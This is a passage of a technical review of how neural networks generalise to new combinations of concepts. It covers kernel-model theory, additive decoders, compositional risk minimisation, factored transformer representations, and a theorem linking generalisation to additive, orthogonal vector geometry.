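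Success on unseen tasks levelled off at around 16 training tasks. One set of 16 had full pairwise coverage, with every pair of values occurring exactly once. A simple way to construct such a set is to number the values from 0 to 3, combine every object with every container, and give each combination the button whose number is the remainder when the sum of the object's and container's numbers is divided by 4. No smaller set can cover all 48 pairs, since each task contains only three.

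After training on this set, the robot succeeded 78.2% of the time on the other 48 tasks. A robot trained on all 64 tasks averaged 78.6%. When the total number of demonstrations was small, training on the smaller set gave better results than training on all 64 tasks.

Other sets of about 16 tasks also worked well, so these figures don't show that the robot needed exactly this arrangement. The smaller training sets provide better evidence that pairs matter. Among sets of the same size, the robot did better on an unseen task if more of the task's three pairs had occurred in training. But training doesn't always need to include every pair. In a simpler version without buttons, training on eight of the 16 object-container pairs worked about as well as training on all 16.

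At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues trained the robot on four tasks that had no values in common. It did well on these tasks but succeeded on only 0.4% of the others. They then gave it one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, which raised success on the others to 54.7%. A robot trained only on these 64 demonstrations did much worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first robot had already learned the movements but not which movement each instruction called for. The 54.7% does not measure generalisation to unseen tasks, because the robot had by then seen each task once. Another experiment avoids this problem by adding demonstrations of only some tasks. With 16 or 32 added demonstrations, the set with full pairwise coverage led to more success on unseen tasks than randomly chosen sets did.

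Which pairs matter depends on how the instructions affect each other. In another task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers. Its instructions named both objects but only the second container, so the second instruction limited where the robot could put the first object. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but reduced the number of different pairs of first object and second container from 12 to four. The robot then succeeded less often on unseen tasks and put both objects into the same container more often.

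They also tried giving the robot only the instruction for its current step. This worked well for the button task, even with few training tasks, because the choice of button doesn't affect where the object goes. It could not work for the task with the two containers, however many combinations the training data covered, because the robot had to place the first object without knowing where the second would go.

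## Why training finds a solution that generalises

Suppose a network has to produce a number for each coloured shape, and its training data include the blue circle, the red circle and the blue square, but not the red square. It can fit these data perfectly whatever number it gives for the red square. Training on more combinations does not solve this problem, because a large enough network can memorise whatever combinations it trains on. Something besides the data must favour the solution that generalises. Researchers have investigated whether it comes from which weights gradient descent reaches, from using models whose form matches the process that generated the data, or from a more general bias towards simple solutions.

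### Kernel models

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel model responds to a new input x by comparing it with the N training inputs:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_N K(x, x_N).

Training sets only the numbers a₁ to a_N. This is equivalent to training a linear output layer on a fixed vector for each input, where the kernel is the inner product of two inputs' vectors. Many output layers may fit the data, but gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Neural networks that are very wide, or that start with large weights, behave much like kernel models because their internal vectors hardly change during training.

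In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) work out how kernel models treat new combinations. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many concept values they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. A very wide network with random weights preserves this property from one layer to the next.

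In the example with three training cells, let an input's similarity to itself be 1, to an input that shares one value s, and to an input that shares none 0. Solving for the numbers a gives the model's output for the red square:

f(red, square) = s [f(red, circle) + f(blue, square) − 2s f(blue, circle)] / (1 − 2s²).

If the input vectors simply list the colour and the shape, s is 0.5 and the formula reduces to

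f(red, square) = f(red, circle) + f(blue, square) − f(blue, circle).

This is the parallelogram rule applied to outputs instead of vectors. It works whenever the correct output is a number for the colour plus a number for the shape. Exclusive-or does not have this form, since its output is 1 if the object is either red or square but not both, and −1 otherwise. The training outputs are then 1 for the red circle, 1 for the blue square and −1 for the blue circle, so the model predicts 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3 for the red square instead of −1. With a smaller s, the prediction is still positive and therefore still wrong. However, these three training combinations give no learner any evidence for exclusive-or over a sum.

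Lippl and Stachenfeld's general theorem covers any number of concepts. The model's output is a sum with one term for each value in the input and one for each combination of those values that occurred together in a training input. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. The red circle has terms for "red", for "circle" and for the pair. The pair's term can take any value, so the model can fit any training data. The red square was not in the training data and has no term for its pair, so its output is the sum of the terms for "red" and "square".

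With three concepts, terms for pairs of concepts make more tasks solvable. In one task, a context determines which of two features decides the category. The test pairs the features in new ways, but every feature has occurred in every context during training. The model can therefore use one term for the context and the first feature and another for the context and the second feature, and set the term for the irrelevant feature to zero. This would not work if the test included a feature in a context where it had not occurred before.

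There are other tasks the model cannot solve, however much evidence the training data contain. Suppose six items fall into two groups, and the model has to judge whether two items belong together. If A belongs with B and B belongs with C, it should infer that A belongs with C. Adding up one number for each item cannot represent this, for the same reason that it cannot represent exclusive-or. The model can solve the similar task of judging which of two items ranks higher, because the difference between two ranks is a sum of this kind.

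### Memorisation and shortcuts

Kernel models can also do badly on tasks that suit them. Suppose the task is to identify colour, with −1 for red and 1 for blue, and s is 0.4, so that the vectors represent particular pairs as well as single values. The formula then gives −0.47 for the red square instead of −1. Training keeps the sum of the squared weights small by spreading each answer over several weights, including some that are specific to the pair. The part of the answer that comes from those weights is missing for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

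They calculated its size for a task where each of two items stands for a hidden number from −4 to 4 and the model has to add them. If training includes every pair in which at least one item comes from a set of p items that average zero, the model multiplies the correct answer for each new pair by

ps / (1 + (p − 2)s).

With s = 0.4, this is 0.67 for p = 1 and 0.89 for p = 4, so wider coverage reduces the leak. Depth increases the leak, because s approaches zero as layers are added to a random network, and the network becomes a look-up table.

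The other failure is learning a shortcut. In the hardest version of the context task, the training set omits every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second feature indicates category 1. Among the remaining inputs, two-thirds of those in the first context belong to category 1, and two-thirds of those in the second belong to category 2. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the training data right from the context alone and memorise the rest. But the context alone always gives the wrong answer on the omitted inputs. Each kernel model got either all or none of them right, depending on how strongly its vectors represented pairs relative to single values. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether separate representations of concepts help generalisation.

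### Networks that learn their own features

To test how far the theory applies to image networks, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained three kinds on handwritten digits or small photographs placed side by side. When the networks had to add the hidden numbers, their answers to new pairs were roughly proportional to the correct sums but too close to zero. The answers improved with wider coverage, as predicted. They also improved when the images were further apart, which makes a convolutional network less likely to represent them as a pair. On the context task, accuracy on new combinations was above chance in the easier versions and below chance in the hardest.

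However, these networks were not kernel models. In the convolutional networks, s changed substantially during training, and the size of the leak did not follow the formula. On a version of the addition task without images, deep networks trained on pairs containing −4 or 4 handled all the numbers between them perfectly, although the theory predicts a leak.

Networks that learn features can solve a task that the theory rules out for kernel models. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks to judge whether two items belong together. Networks with large initial weights failed on new pairs, as predicted, while those with small initial weights succeeded. They argue that small initial weights lead to solutions with few active units. If one unit detects both the pair A and B and the pair B and C, it also detects the pair A and C. Convolutional networks trained on images of the items improved in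 the same way, provided the two images were far enough apart.

The weakest premise of the kernel theory is therefore that the vectors are fixed. The theory explains why a network whose vectors already separate the concepts tends to extend its answers additively to new combinations, and why it does so imperfectly, but not how the network learns to separate the concepts.

### Models whose form matches the data

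A different approach is to assume that the data arise from separate components and to prove that a model built the same way must generalise. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to draw two simple shapes from a list of each shape's position, size, colour and form. In the training images, one shape always stayed at or near a standard setting while the other varied.

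A single network that drew the whole image reached an R² of 0.948 on images of this kind but −0.50 over all combinations, which is worse than always drawing the average image. A second model drew each shape separately and merged the drawings by a fixed rule that lets one shape cover the other. It reached 0.951 over all combinations, with the same training data and about the same number of parameters.

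Their theorem, in outline, is that the second kind of model generalises if it fits the training data perfectly, uses the true merging rule, and has trained on every setting of every component in sufficiently varied combinations with the others. For overlapping shapes, the last condition means that every part of the shape behind must be visible in some training image. When the two shapes were almost always in similar positions, so that parts of the shape behind were never visible, R² fell to 0.589. A further model with transparent drawings violated the condition and still reached 0.979, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

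Wiedemer and colleagues gave their models the true description of every image. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, gave theirs only the images. An encoder turns each image into a short vector, and a decoder rebuilds the image as a sum of pictures, each computed from a separate block of the vector. If the true images are also sums of this kind, and the model rebuilds the training images perfectly, each block corresponds to one object. The decoder can then draw every new combination of familiar object settings.

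The proof requires the training settings to form one connected region and the pictures to depend on the settings in a sufficiently non-linear way. A linear dependence would leave the directions undetermined, which is the problem sparse methods address.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested this by training decoders on images of two balls at varying heights, never both in the upper half. The additive decoder could draw both balls high up, but a decoder without the additive form could not, even though it rebuilt the training images almost as well. They point out that separating the objects in the vector is not enough, because the decoder must also be unable to treat a new combination in a way unrelated to how it treats the combinations in training.

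### A guarantee for classifiers

The additive decoder cannot represent one object hiding another, since the picture is then no longer a sum. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, make a weaker assumption, and their theorem is short enough to state in full. Let z = (z₁, …, z_m) be a combination of values of m concepts, and let x be an input. Assume that the probability density of the inputs with combination z has the form

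p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z).

The energy E_i(x, z_i) measures how poorly x fits one concept value, and Z(z) is the number that makes the density integrate to 1. The energies can be any functions for which Z(z) is finite.

Now write σ(z) for the list that has a 1 for every concept value in z and a 0 for every other value. A combination z′ belongs to the affine hull of the training support if there are weights α_z, possibly negative, such that

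σ(z′) = Σ α_z σ(z) and Σ α_z = 1,

where both sums run over the training support.

**Theorem.** Suppose the true density p and the learned density p̂ both have the additive form above, and p̂(x | z) = p(x | z) for every z in the training support. Then p̂(x | z′) = p(x | z′) for every z′ in the affine hull.

The proof starts from the training combinations, where the true and learned densities are equal. For each one, the total true and learned energies therefore differ only by a constant that does not depend on x. The totals for z′ are weighted sums of these training totals, with the same weights α_z for the true and learned energies, so they also differ only by a constant. Dividing by Z(z′) removes this constant, so the true and learned densities are equal for z′ too.

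Take photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, with no waterbirds on land in the training set. The weights for the missing group are 1, 1 and −1:

log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | waterbird, water) + log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + constant.

The parallelogram rule thus holds for log-densities, although the images need not be sums. With two concepts, any connected support is enough to reach every combination of its values, because one can alternately add and subtract along a chain of training combinations. With more concepts, connectedness is not enough, as the earlier example of red circles and green squares showed. Mahajan and colleagues also proved that their assumptions allow no guarantee outside the affine hull.

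The hull grows quickly. If m concepts have d values each and the training combinations are random, then

2c(md + d log d)

draws are enough to cover all dᵐ combinations with a probability above 1 − 1/c, as long as d is sufficiently large. For ten concepts with ten values each and c = 20, this formula gives about 4,900 draws out of ten billion combinations.

Estimating the density of images is difficult, so Mahajan and colleagues train a classifier instead. Its score for a combination is the sum of one term per concept value and a constant specific to that combination. Training sets the constants for the training combinations, and afterwards they calculate the constants for the new combinations from the training data. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on several standard datasets, removing one group of examples from the training set at a time. The table gives the accuracy on the worst-performing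 group, averaged over the choice of removed group. The third column shows the best of three other methods that use the group labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | Additive classifier | Additive classifier, no group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 60.5% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
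| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 7.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

The calculated constants are essential. Without them, the additive classifier's accuracy on Waterbirds drops to 55.7%.

Natural data probably satisfy these assumptions only roughly. If the additive form were exact and the classifier had learned it perfectly, removing a group would not affect accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by 1 to 16 percentage points. Some of that loss may instead come from limited training data. The other two theorems require more. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for combining components is unknown in cases like language, and real objects often hide one another.

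A bigger limitation is that all three guarantees apply only to models with a matching form, which an ordinary network does not have. The single network that Wiedemer and colleagues trained fitted the training images but failed on the rest. The theorems show that certain biases would be enough for generalisation, but not that ordinary training supplies any of them.

### Short descriptions

Perhaps training favours simple solutions in general, and compositional solutions happen to be simple. Kolmogorov complexity is one way to make "simple" precise. The complexity K(Z) of an object Z is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z when given W.

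Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, use this to define how compositional a set of vectors Z is. They assume that the shortest program for Z first writes a string of symbols for each vector and then turns the strings into vectors by a fixed rule, correcting any errors. If W is the collection of strings, the compositionality of Z is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W).

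The ratio is high if the vectors as a whole take a long program to describe but the rule for building them from symbols is short.

For example, suppose 10,000 inputs vary in three concepts with ten values each, and writing down one vector takes 100 bits. Naming one of the 1,000 combinations takes about 10 bits, so the strings for all the inputs take about 100,000 bits. If the vectors are additive, the rule needs one vector for each of the 30 concept values, or 3,000 bits. Ignoring errors and small overheads, C(Z) is then 103,000 / 3,000, or about 34. If every combination has its own arbitrary vector, the rule is a table of 1,000 vectors, which takes 100,000 bits, and C(Z) is only 200,000 / 100,000, or 2.

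Unlike tree reconstruction error, this definition does not require the researcher to supply the parts. It also gives a low score to vectors that are nearly all the same, which tree reconstruction error does not penalise. Nobody can compute the score exactly, though, because that would mean searching through all possible programs. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated it for artificial vectors whose construction they knew, and it behaved as intended. For instance, it fell when each word's contribution depended on its neighbours.

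A later paper applies the idea to data instead of vectors. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, compare the best model of a whole with the best models of its parts. If m_x is the model that gives the shortest description of x, the new structure that appears when x_a and x_b form x is

K(m_x | m_{x_a}, m_{x_b}).

Their example is a program in two halves. If the same block of code occurs once in each half, turning it into a reusable function shortens the program only when the halves are combined, so the joint model contains a function that neither separate model has. If the halves are unrelated, the best model of the whole is the two separate models side by side, and the quantity is close to zero. It is also close to zero if both halves use a function that already shortens one of them on its own.

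If training favoured short descriptions, this would help to explain why the number of combinations in the training set matters. In an n × n grid with k training combinations per value, a table needs nk entries and an additive rule needs 2n parts. The two are equally long when k = 2, so brevity gives almost no reason to choose the rule, but the rule is shorter when k is larger. This agrees with Uselis and colleagues' poor results with two combinations per value, although other explanations would too.

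The argument lacks evidence that gradient descent minimises description length. In kernel models, gradient descent minimises the sum of squared weights, and the memorisation leak shows that this can favour a mixture of the rule and a lookup table over the rule alone.

### Transformers trained on five hidden processes

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) looked for a bias towards separate parts in trained networks. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. They assigned each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of symbols its own arbitrary number and trained a transformer to predict the next number in the sequence. Nothing in the data indicated that there were five processes.

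To predict well, the transformer has to keep track of what the sequence so far implies about each hidden state. Suppose two processes have two states each, and the first is in state 1 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4. If the processes are independent, these two numbers determine the probabilities of all four joint states, for example 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for both being in state 1. Otherwise the two numbers are not enough. For example, two processes that are always in the same state, with equal chances of state 1 and state 2, have the same separate probabilities as two independent coin flips but different joint probabilities.

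In the experiment, each of the five processes has a state with three dimensions. A joint code has 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, of which 242 can vary because probabilities add up to 1. A factored code, which tracks each process separately, needs only 5 × 2 = 10. Shai and colleagues call the joint code a tensor product. It multiplies the states of all the processes together, unlike a tensor product representation, which binds fillers to roles and adds up many small products. The factored code has additive structure, with one part for each process.

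The trained transformer used a nearly factored code. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its vectors, whereas a joint code would have needed 135. The parts for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other. The main transformer's vectors had only 120 numbers, too few for the full joint code, but transformers with 480 gave similar results. A factored code also appeared when the processes influenced each other, as long as the visible symbols accounted for all of that influence.

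Shai and colleagues then made the factored code inadequate by replacing some of the numbers in the sequence with random ones. A reader cannot tell which numbers are genuine, and this uncertainty affects all five processes at once, so knowledge about one becomes linked to knowledge about the others. At every noise level, the transformers first came to use about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. They continued to do so when there was little noise, but with more noise they later used more dimensions and made better predictions.

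Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers are biased towards factored codes even when these make predictions worse. Another possibility is that gradient descent first learns whatever reduces error the most, and tracking each process separately removes most of the error. The early stage would then reflect the strength of the signals in the data rather than a bias specific to factored codes. Simple recurrent networks gave similar results at small sizes, but in larger ones the variance spread more evenly over many dimensions, so the bias may also depend on the architecture.

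The experiment measured the transformers' vectors but did not test generalisation to new combinations of symbols. Such a test would hardly have been possible, because each combination has its own number, and a network cannot learn what a number stands for without receiving it. The result suggests that additive structure is a natural outcome of training on data with independent parts.

### The order in which networks learn combinations

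The course of training also provides evidence about how networks arrive at a general solution. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The model received a code for shape, colour and size, each with two values. The training images showed only four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one respect.

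The model first learned to draw the four training combinations correctly, then the three that differ in one respect from the nearest training combination, such as a large blue triangle, and finally the small blue triangle, which differs in two. The training set does not have pairwise coverage, since it contains no blue triangle, but its affine hull contains all eight combinations. For the small blue triangle, the weights are −2 for the large red circle and 1 for each of the other three training combinations. We would therefore expect this outcome if the model had learned a separate contribution for each concept value, though Okawa and colleagues did not test for that.

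The ability to draw new combinations appeared suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain that an image is right only if its shape, colour and size are all right, so the probabilities of getting each one right multiply. If each probability rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, their product rises from 0.13 to 0.34 to 0.73. They also defined accuracy as the product of three such probabilities, so some of the suddenness comes from the measure. The steady improvement in each probability suggests that the model was learning separate abilities rather than whole combinations. Combinations of rarer concept values took considerably more training. Okawa and colleagues caution that findings from such a small system may not transfer directly to large image generators.

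*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) extends the study of diffusion models to data in which small features combine into larger ones over several levels, following an artificial grammar. The number of training examples the models need grows only polynomially with the size of the data, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. This is because the models learn features from the examples and combine them level by level into new data. The grammars are tree-shaped, so the result does not cover data whose parts interact across branches.

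## Whether generalisation to new combinations requires additive geometry

The theorems in the previous section give sufficient conditions for generalisation. The reverse question is whether a network that generalises to new combinations must have additive vectors. Uselis and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain premises, it must, and that the parts for different concepts must also be orthogonal. In a summary for non-specialists, they write that there is "essentially no choice". The proof holds, but its premises require considerably more than correct answers on new combinations.

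### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns an encoder whose weights no longer change, and linear classifiers that someone trains on its vectors. There are k concepts with two values each, such as red and green, and each concept has its own classifier. The classifier for concept i gives a vector z the score

s = w_i · z + b_i,

and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), that the concept has its second value. Training adjusts w_i and b_i by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the correct value gets a low probability.

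The classifiers train on some of the 2ᵏ combinations. Uselis and colleagues specify a family of allowed training supports and imagine training a fresh set of classifiers on each. They then make three demands:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some point in the vector space is one that the classifiers assign to that combination.
- **Transferability:** the classifiers are right about every combination, whichever allowed support they trained on.
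- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different allowed supports give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability already implies divisibility. Uselis and colleagues list divisibility separately because it is enough by itself to set a minimum number of dimensions for the vectors.

The theorem covers two families of supports. One consists of all supports with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the grid. The other consists of all crosses, where a cross is one combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in one concept. With ten concepts, a support in the first family has 513 of the 1,024 combinations, and a cross has 11. With two concepts, both families consist of every set of three of the four combinations.

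If the three demands hold for either family, the vectors are exactly additive, and for any two concepts i and j,

(u_{i,1} − u_{i,0}) · (u_{j,1} − u_{j,0}) = 0.

### Training on three combinations out of four

The proof depends on where gradient descent puts the boundary between two classes. If a flat boundary can separate them, training gradually turns the classifier towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training vectors on either side. This boundary can be found by hand from the convex hull of each class, which is the set of all weighted averages of its vectors. For two vectors, the hull is the line segment between them. The maximum-margin boundary cuts the shortest segment between the two hulls in half at right angles.

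Suppose a red circle has the vector (0, 0), a green circle (2, 0) and a red square (0, 2). If the vectors are additive, the green square is at (2, 2). The table shows how the colour boundary depends on which combination is missing from training, with the green square at this position and at two others.

| Missing from training | Green square at (2, 2) | At (2.5, 2.5) | At (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
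| red circle | x = 1 | 5x − y = 4 | 3x − y = 2 |
| green circle | x = 1 | 5x + y = 8.5 | 3x + y = 7 |
| red square | x = 1 | x = 1 | x = 1 |
| green square | x = 1 | x = 1 | x = 1 |

The additive vectors give the same boundary whichever combination is missing from training. With the green square at (2.5, 2.5), the boundary tilts when either circle is missing, but it still puts all four vectors on the correct side. The same is true of the shape boundaries, because exchanging the two coordinates exchanges colour and shape. Transferability therefore holds, but stability fails. For example, an unusual image with the vector (1.2, 0) is classified as green if the green square was missing from training, but as red if the green circle was missing.

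Transferability also fails when the green square is at (3, 3). A classifier trained without the green circle has the boundary 3x + y = 7, but 3x + y is only 6 at the green circle's position, (2, 0), so the classifier mislabels it as red. In this example, the green square can move out to about (2.73, 2.73) before any classifier makes a mistake.

Even if we require correct answers on the missing combination from all four training sets, the vectors need not be additive. This requirement only limits how far they can depart from additivity. If we also require stability, the vectors must be additive.

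### Why stable boundaries force additive vectors

During training, the weights of such a classifier keep growing and only their direction settles. The proof therefore rescales each classifier so that the nearest training vectors score exactly 1 or −1. A shortened version of the proof has three steps.

1. Pick any combination and any concept, say colour. Both families include a support in which this combination is the only example of its colour. The maximum-margin boundary is as close to this lone vector as to the nearest vector of the other colour, so the lone vector scores exactly 1 or −1. By stability, the colour classifier is the same for every support. All green combinations therefore score 1 for colour and all red ones −1.

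2. Now suppose the lone combination is red. The shortest segment from its vector to the green hull is perpendicular to the boundary and spans the gap between scores of −1 and 1. It is therefore the same vector s_colour whichever red combination we start from. The segment ends at a weighted average of green vectors. For another concept, such as shape, this average scores between −1 and 1. Starting from a red square, which scores 1 for shape, the step can only lower the shape score or leave it alone. Starting from a red circle, which scores −1, it can only raise the score or leave it alone. But adding a fixed vector changes a linear score by the same amount everywhere, so the change must be zero.

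3. The segment from the red square therefore ends at a point that still scores 1 for shape. An average of numbers no greater than 1 can only equal 1 if all of them do, so only squares contribute to this average. The same reasoning applies to every other concept. This leaves a single vector, that of the combination that differs from the starting one only in colour.

Changing red to green thus always adds s_colour, whatever the other values are, so the vectors are additive. Since adding s_colour does not change the shape score, s_colour is orthogonal to the shape classifier's weights. Those weights point in the direction of s_shape, so s_colour and s_shape are orthogonal.

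### Whether the premises describe real networks

The theorem assumes a fixed encoder, with classifiers retrained on different combinations. In practice, developers usually train an encoder once, on one dataset, and its vectors depend on which combinations that dataset contains. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge this and leave its consequences to future work.

The premise does fit linear probing. Uselis and colleagues also apply it to CLIP, treating CLIP's text vectors as the weights of classifiers for image vectors. However, those text vectors come from the original training, so they do not show the effect of retraining the classifiers on other supports. A network trained end to end on one support could answer correctly on every new combination without satisfying the theorem's premises.

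Stability is the most demanding premise. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation that may hold only approximately. They defend it by arguing that without it, a boundary can pass arbitrarily close to the vectors it separates, and retraining on another support can divide the space quite differently. They also show that vectors can be linearly decodable without being additive, however many values each concept has.

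This is a good reason to want some stability, but the proof uses exact agreement between all allowed supports, including many that nobody would choose. The theorem does not establish how close to additive the vectors must be if the classifiers only nearly agree. In the worked example, moving the green square slightly away from (2, 2) tilts the boundaries only slightly, so the conclusion might weaken gradually. Uselis and colleagues propose studying approximate stability and average supports instead of the worst case.

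The theorem also assumes that the classifiers are linear. Uselis and colleagues reply that any non-linear layers can be counted as part of the encoder, so the theorem applies to the vectors just before the final linear layer. They add that some restriction on the classifiers is necessary, because a powerful enough classifier could memorise an answer for every distinct vector. Their reply works for a network whose final layer is linear, but the conclusion then covers only the vectors entering that layer. Vectors in earlier layers can have some other structure that later layers convert into an additive one.

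In their 2025 paper, Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes and small non-linear networks on the vectors of pretrained models. On pictures of abstract shapes, with 93% of combinations in training, linear probes on one of the larger models reached 86% accuracy and the non-linear networks reached 95%. With 25% of combinations in training, the accuracies for the same model were 68% and 70%. A non-linear classifier can therefore generalise to new combinations better than a linear one trained on the same vectors, at least when it has been trained on many combinations.

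The restriction to two values per concept is easier to relax. Suppose the premises hold for every choice of two values per concept, with classifiers trained on those values alone. Changing red to green then shifts the vector by the same amount in any two contexts, because some two-valued grid contains both contexts. The whole grid is therefore additive. But this extra assumption about many separate classifiers does not follow from the success of one classifier that chooses among all the colours.

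For concepts with more values, Uselis and colleagues ran experiments with up to ten concepts and 96 values each, adjusting vectors and classifiers together until the classifiers identified the concept values. R² was at least 0.7 in most settings, and the parts for different concepts came closer to right angles as the number of concepts grew. These results show what geometry ordinary losses tend to produce, but they do not establish whether generalisation requires it, because the experiments did not withhold combinations for testing.

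The theorem also covers only the task of recognising an input's concept values. Uselis and colleagues note that a list of concept values does not capture which attribute belongs to which object or how objects are arranged. Carrying out "jump twice" requires more than recognising "jump" and "twice", and the theorem does not establish which vectors a network needs to produce the actions.

### From additive vectors to generalisation

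Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse under the same conditions. If the vectors are additive and the parts for different concepts are orthogonal, classifiers trained on any support in either family classify every combination correctly and agree with one another.

For the colour classifier, any segment from the red hull to the green hull is the sum of the colour shift and some multiples of the other concepts' shifts. The other shifts are at right angles to the colour shift, so by Pythagoras's theorem they can only make the segment longer. The shortest segment is therefore the colour shift itself, which joins any two training combinations that differ only in colour. A cross always contains such a pair. So does any support with more than half the grid, because the 2ᵏ combinations form 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in colour, and any set of more than 2^(k−1) combinations must include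 both members of at least one pair. Every such support therefore leads to the same boundary.

Additivity without orthogonality does not guarantee generalisation to new combinations. If the red circle is still at (0, 0) and the green circle at (2, 0), but the red square is at (1.5, 2) and the green square at (3.5, 2), then changing red to green always adds (2, 0), so the vectors are additive. But a colour classifier trained without the green circle has its boundary at x = 2.5, so it classifies the green circle as red.

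The training vectors in this example contain the information needed for the right answer. By the parallelogram rule, the green circle must be at (0, 0) − (1.5, 2) + (3.5, 2) = (2, 0). A classifier trained on the three original vectors plus this calculated one would get all four right. The ordinary training procedure fails because it does not use the fact that the vectors are additive.

The sufficiency result in the 2025 paper relies on such a calculation. Uselis and colleagues assume that the vectors for two concepts with n values each are exactly additive, and that the parts are as independent as possible, so that together they span 2n − 1 dimensions. Two training combinations per value are then enough to construct linear classifiers that classify all n² combinations correctly. The construction solves for the parts, then uses them to separate colour from shape. The six training cells in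 the earlier grid of three colours and three shapes have the required pattern.

The independence assumption ensures that the colour and shape parts do not overlap, as they would if red squares and green circles had the same vector. The parts do not need to be orthogonal here because the method does not have to find the classifier by maximising the margin.

The arrangement of the training combinations also matters. The proof places them in a cycle that connects all the values. With four colours and four shapes, the training set could instead consist of two separate blocks, each combining two colours with two shapes. Every value would still occur in two combinations, but the support would be disconnected, so the training vectors would not determine the vectors for the other combinations.

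Uselis and colleagues say the parts are often independent in practice, but this can stop being true as the number of values grows. Their later survey found a clear departure from independence in one version of CLIP, where a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the variance among the parts for six object sizes. Six independent parts would vary in five dimensions. Small differences in the other four might still make the parts independent in the strict sense, but a classifier that relied on those differences would be sensitive to noise. Uselis and colleagues expect that a weaker assumption would be enough.

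They tested the construction on pretrained models, estimating the parts from two combinations per value. The models included CLIP and DINO, a family of image encoders trained without captions. On every set of images, the best model identified at least one concept with more than 90% accuracy on combinations not used for the estimates. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on features such as shape, size and orientation. If the vectors had been exactly additive with independent parts, accuracy would have been perfect on every concept, but no model achieved this.

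### One dimension per concept

Uselis and colleagues prove that divisibility alone sets a minimum number of dimensions. If linear classifiers identify every value of k concepts with n values each, in all nᵏ combinations, the vectors must have at least k dimensions.

It is enough to consider two values per concept. Each concept then has one flat boundary, and the k boundaries must divide the space into at least 2ᵏ regions, one for each combination. In d dimensions, k boundaries create at most

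C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the k boundaries. If d is less than k, this is less than 2ᵏ. Three lines in a plane, for example, create at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, but three concepts with two values each have eight combinations.

The minimum number of dimensions does not depend on the number of values, because all of a concept's values can lie along one line. Suppose the coordinate x represents size, with size number j at x = j, and each candidate size j gets the score 2jx − j². At x = 3, sizes 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8, so the correct size scores highest. With one such coordinate per concept, k dimensions are enough for k concepts.

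Suppose the scores must meet a stricter requirement: a classifier for "red" must give one fixed score to everything red and another to everything else. Uselis and colleagues prove that this takes at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for k concepts with n values each. For ten concepts with 100 values each, the minimum rises from 10 to 991, more than the 512 or 768 dimensions of the vectors in the original CLIP models they studied.

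In the experiments with freely adjustable vectors, reaching 99% accuracy usually took close to k dimensions when the values of a concept competed in a single classifier. It took about 2k when each value had its own yes-or-no classifier. Fixing the length of the vectors, as CLIP does, increased the number needed by roughly one.

The bound is compatible with the evidence for superposition, because superposition relies on few features being present at a time, while the classifiers here must handle every combination. If the parts are also additive and orthogonal, each concept has its own directions, perpendicular to those of the other concepts. As the number of concepts in a vector of fixed length grows, fewer directions remain for each, until the values of every concept lie almost on a line.

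### How additive pretrained vision models are

Uselis and colleagues surveyed more than two dozen pretrained image encoders from the CLIP, DINO and SigLIP families. SigLIP resembles CLIP but uses a different loss. The main tests used three sets of images that cover complete grids:

| Images | Concepts | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal, computer-generated animals | 4 | 39,168 |
| dSprites, simple coloured shapes | 6 | 180,000 |
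| MPI3D, photographs of objects | 7 | 64,800 |

After whitening, R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the pretrained models and between 0.12 and 0.42 for an untrained network. The ranges overlap only because scores vary between sets of images. On the same images, every pretrained model scored higher than the untrained network. Sums of parts therefore explain a substantial share of the variation, but far from all of it.

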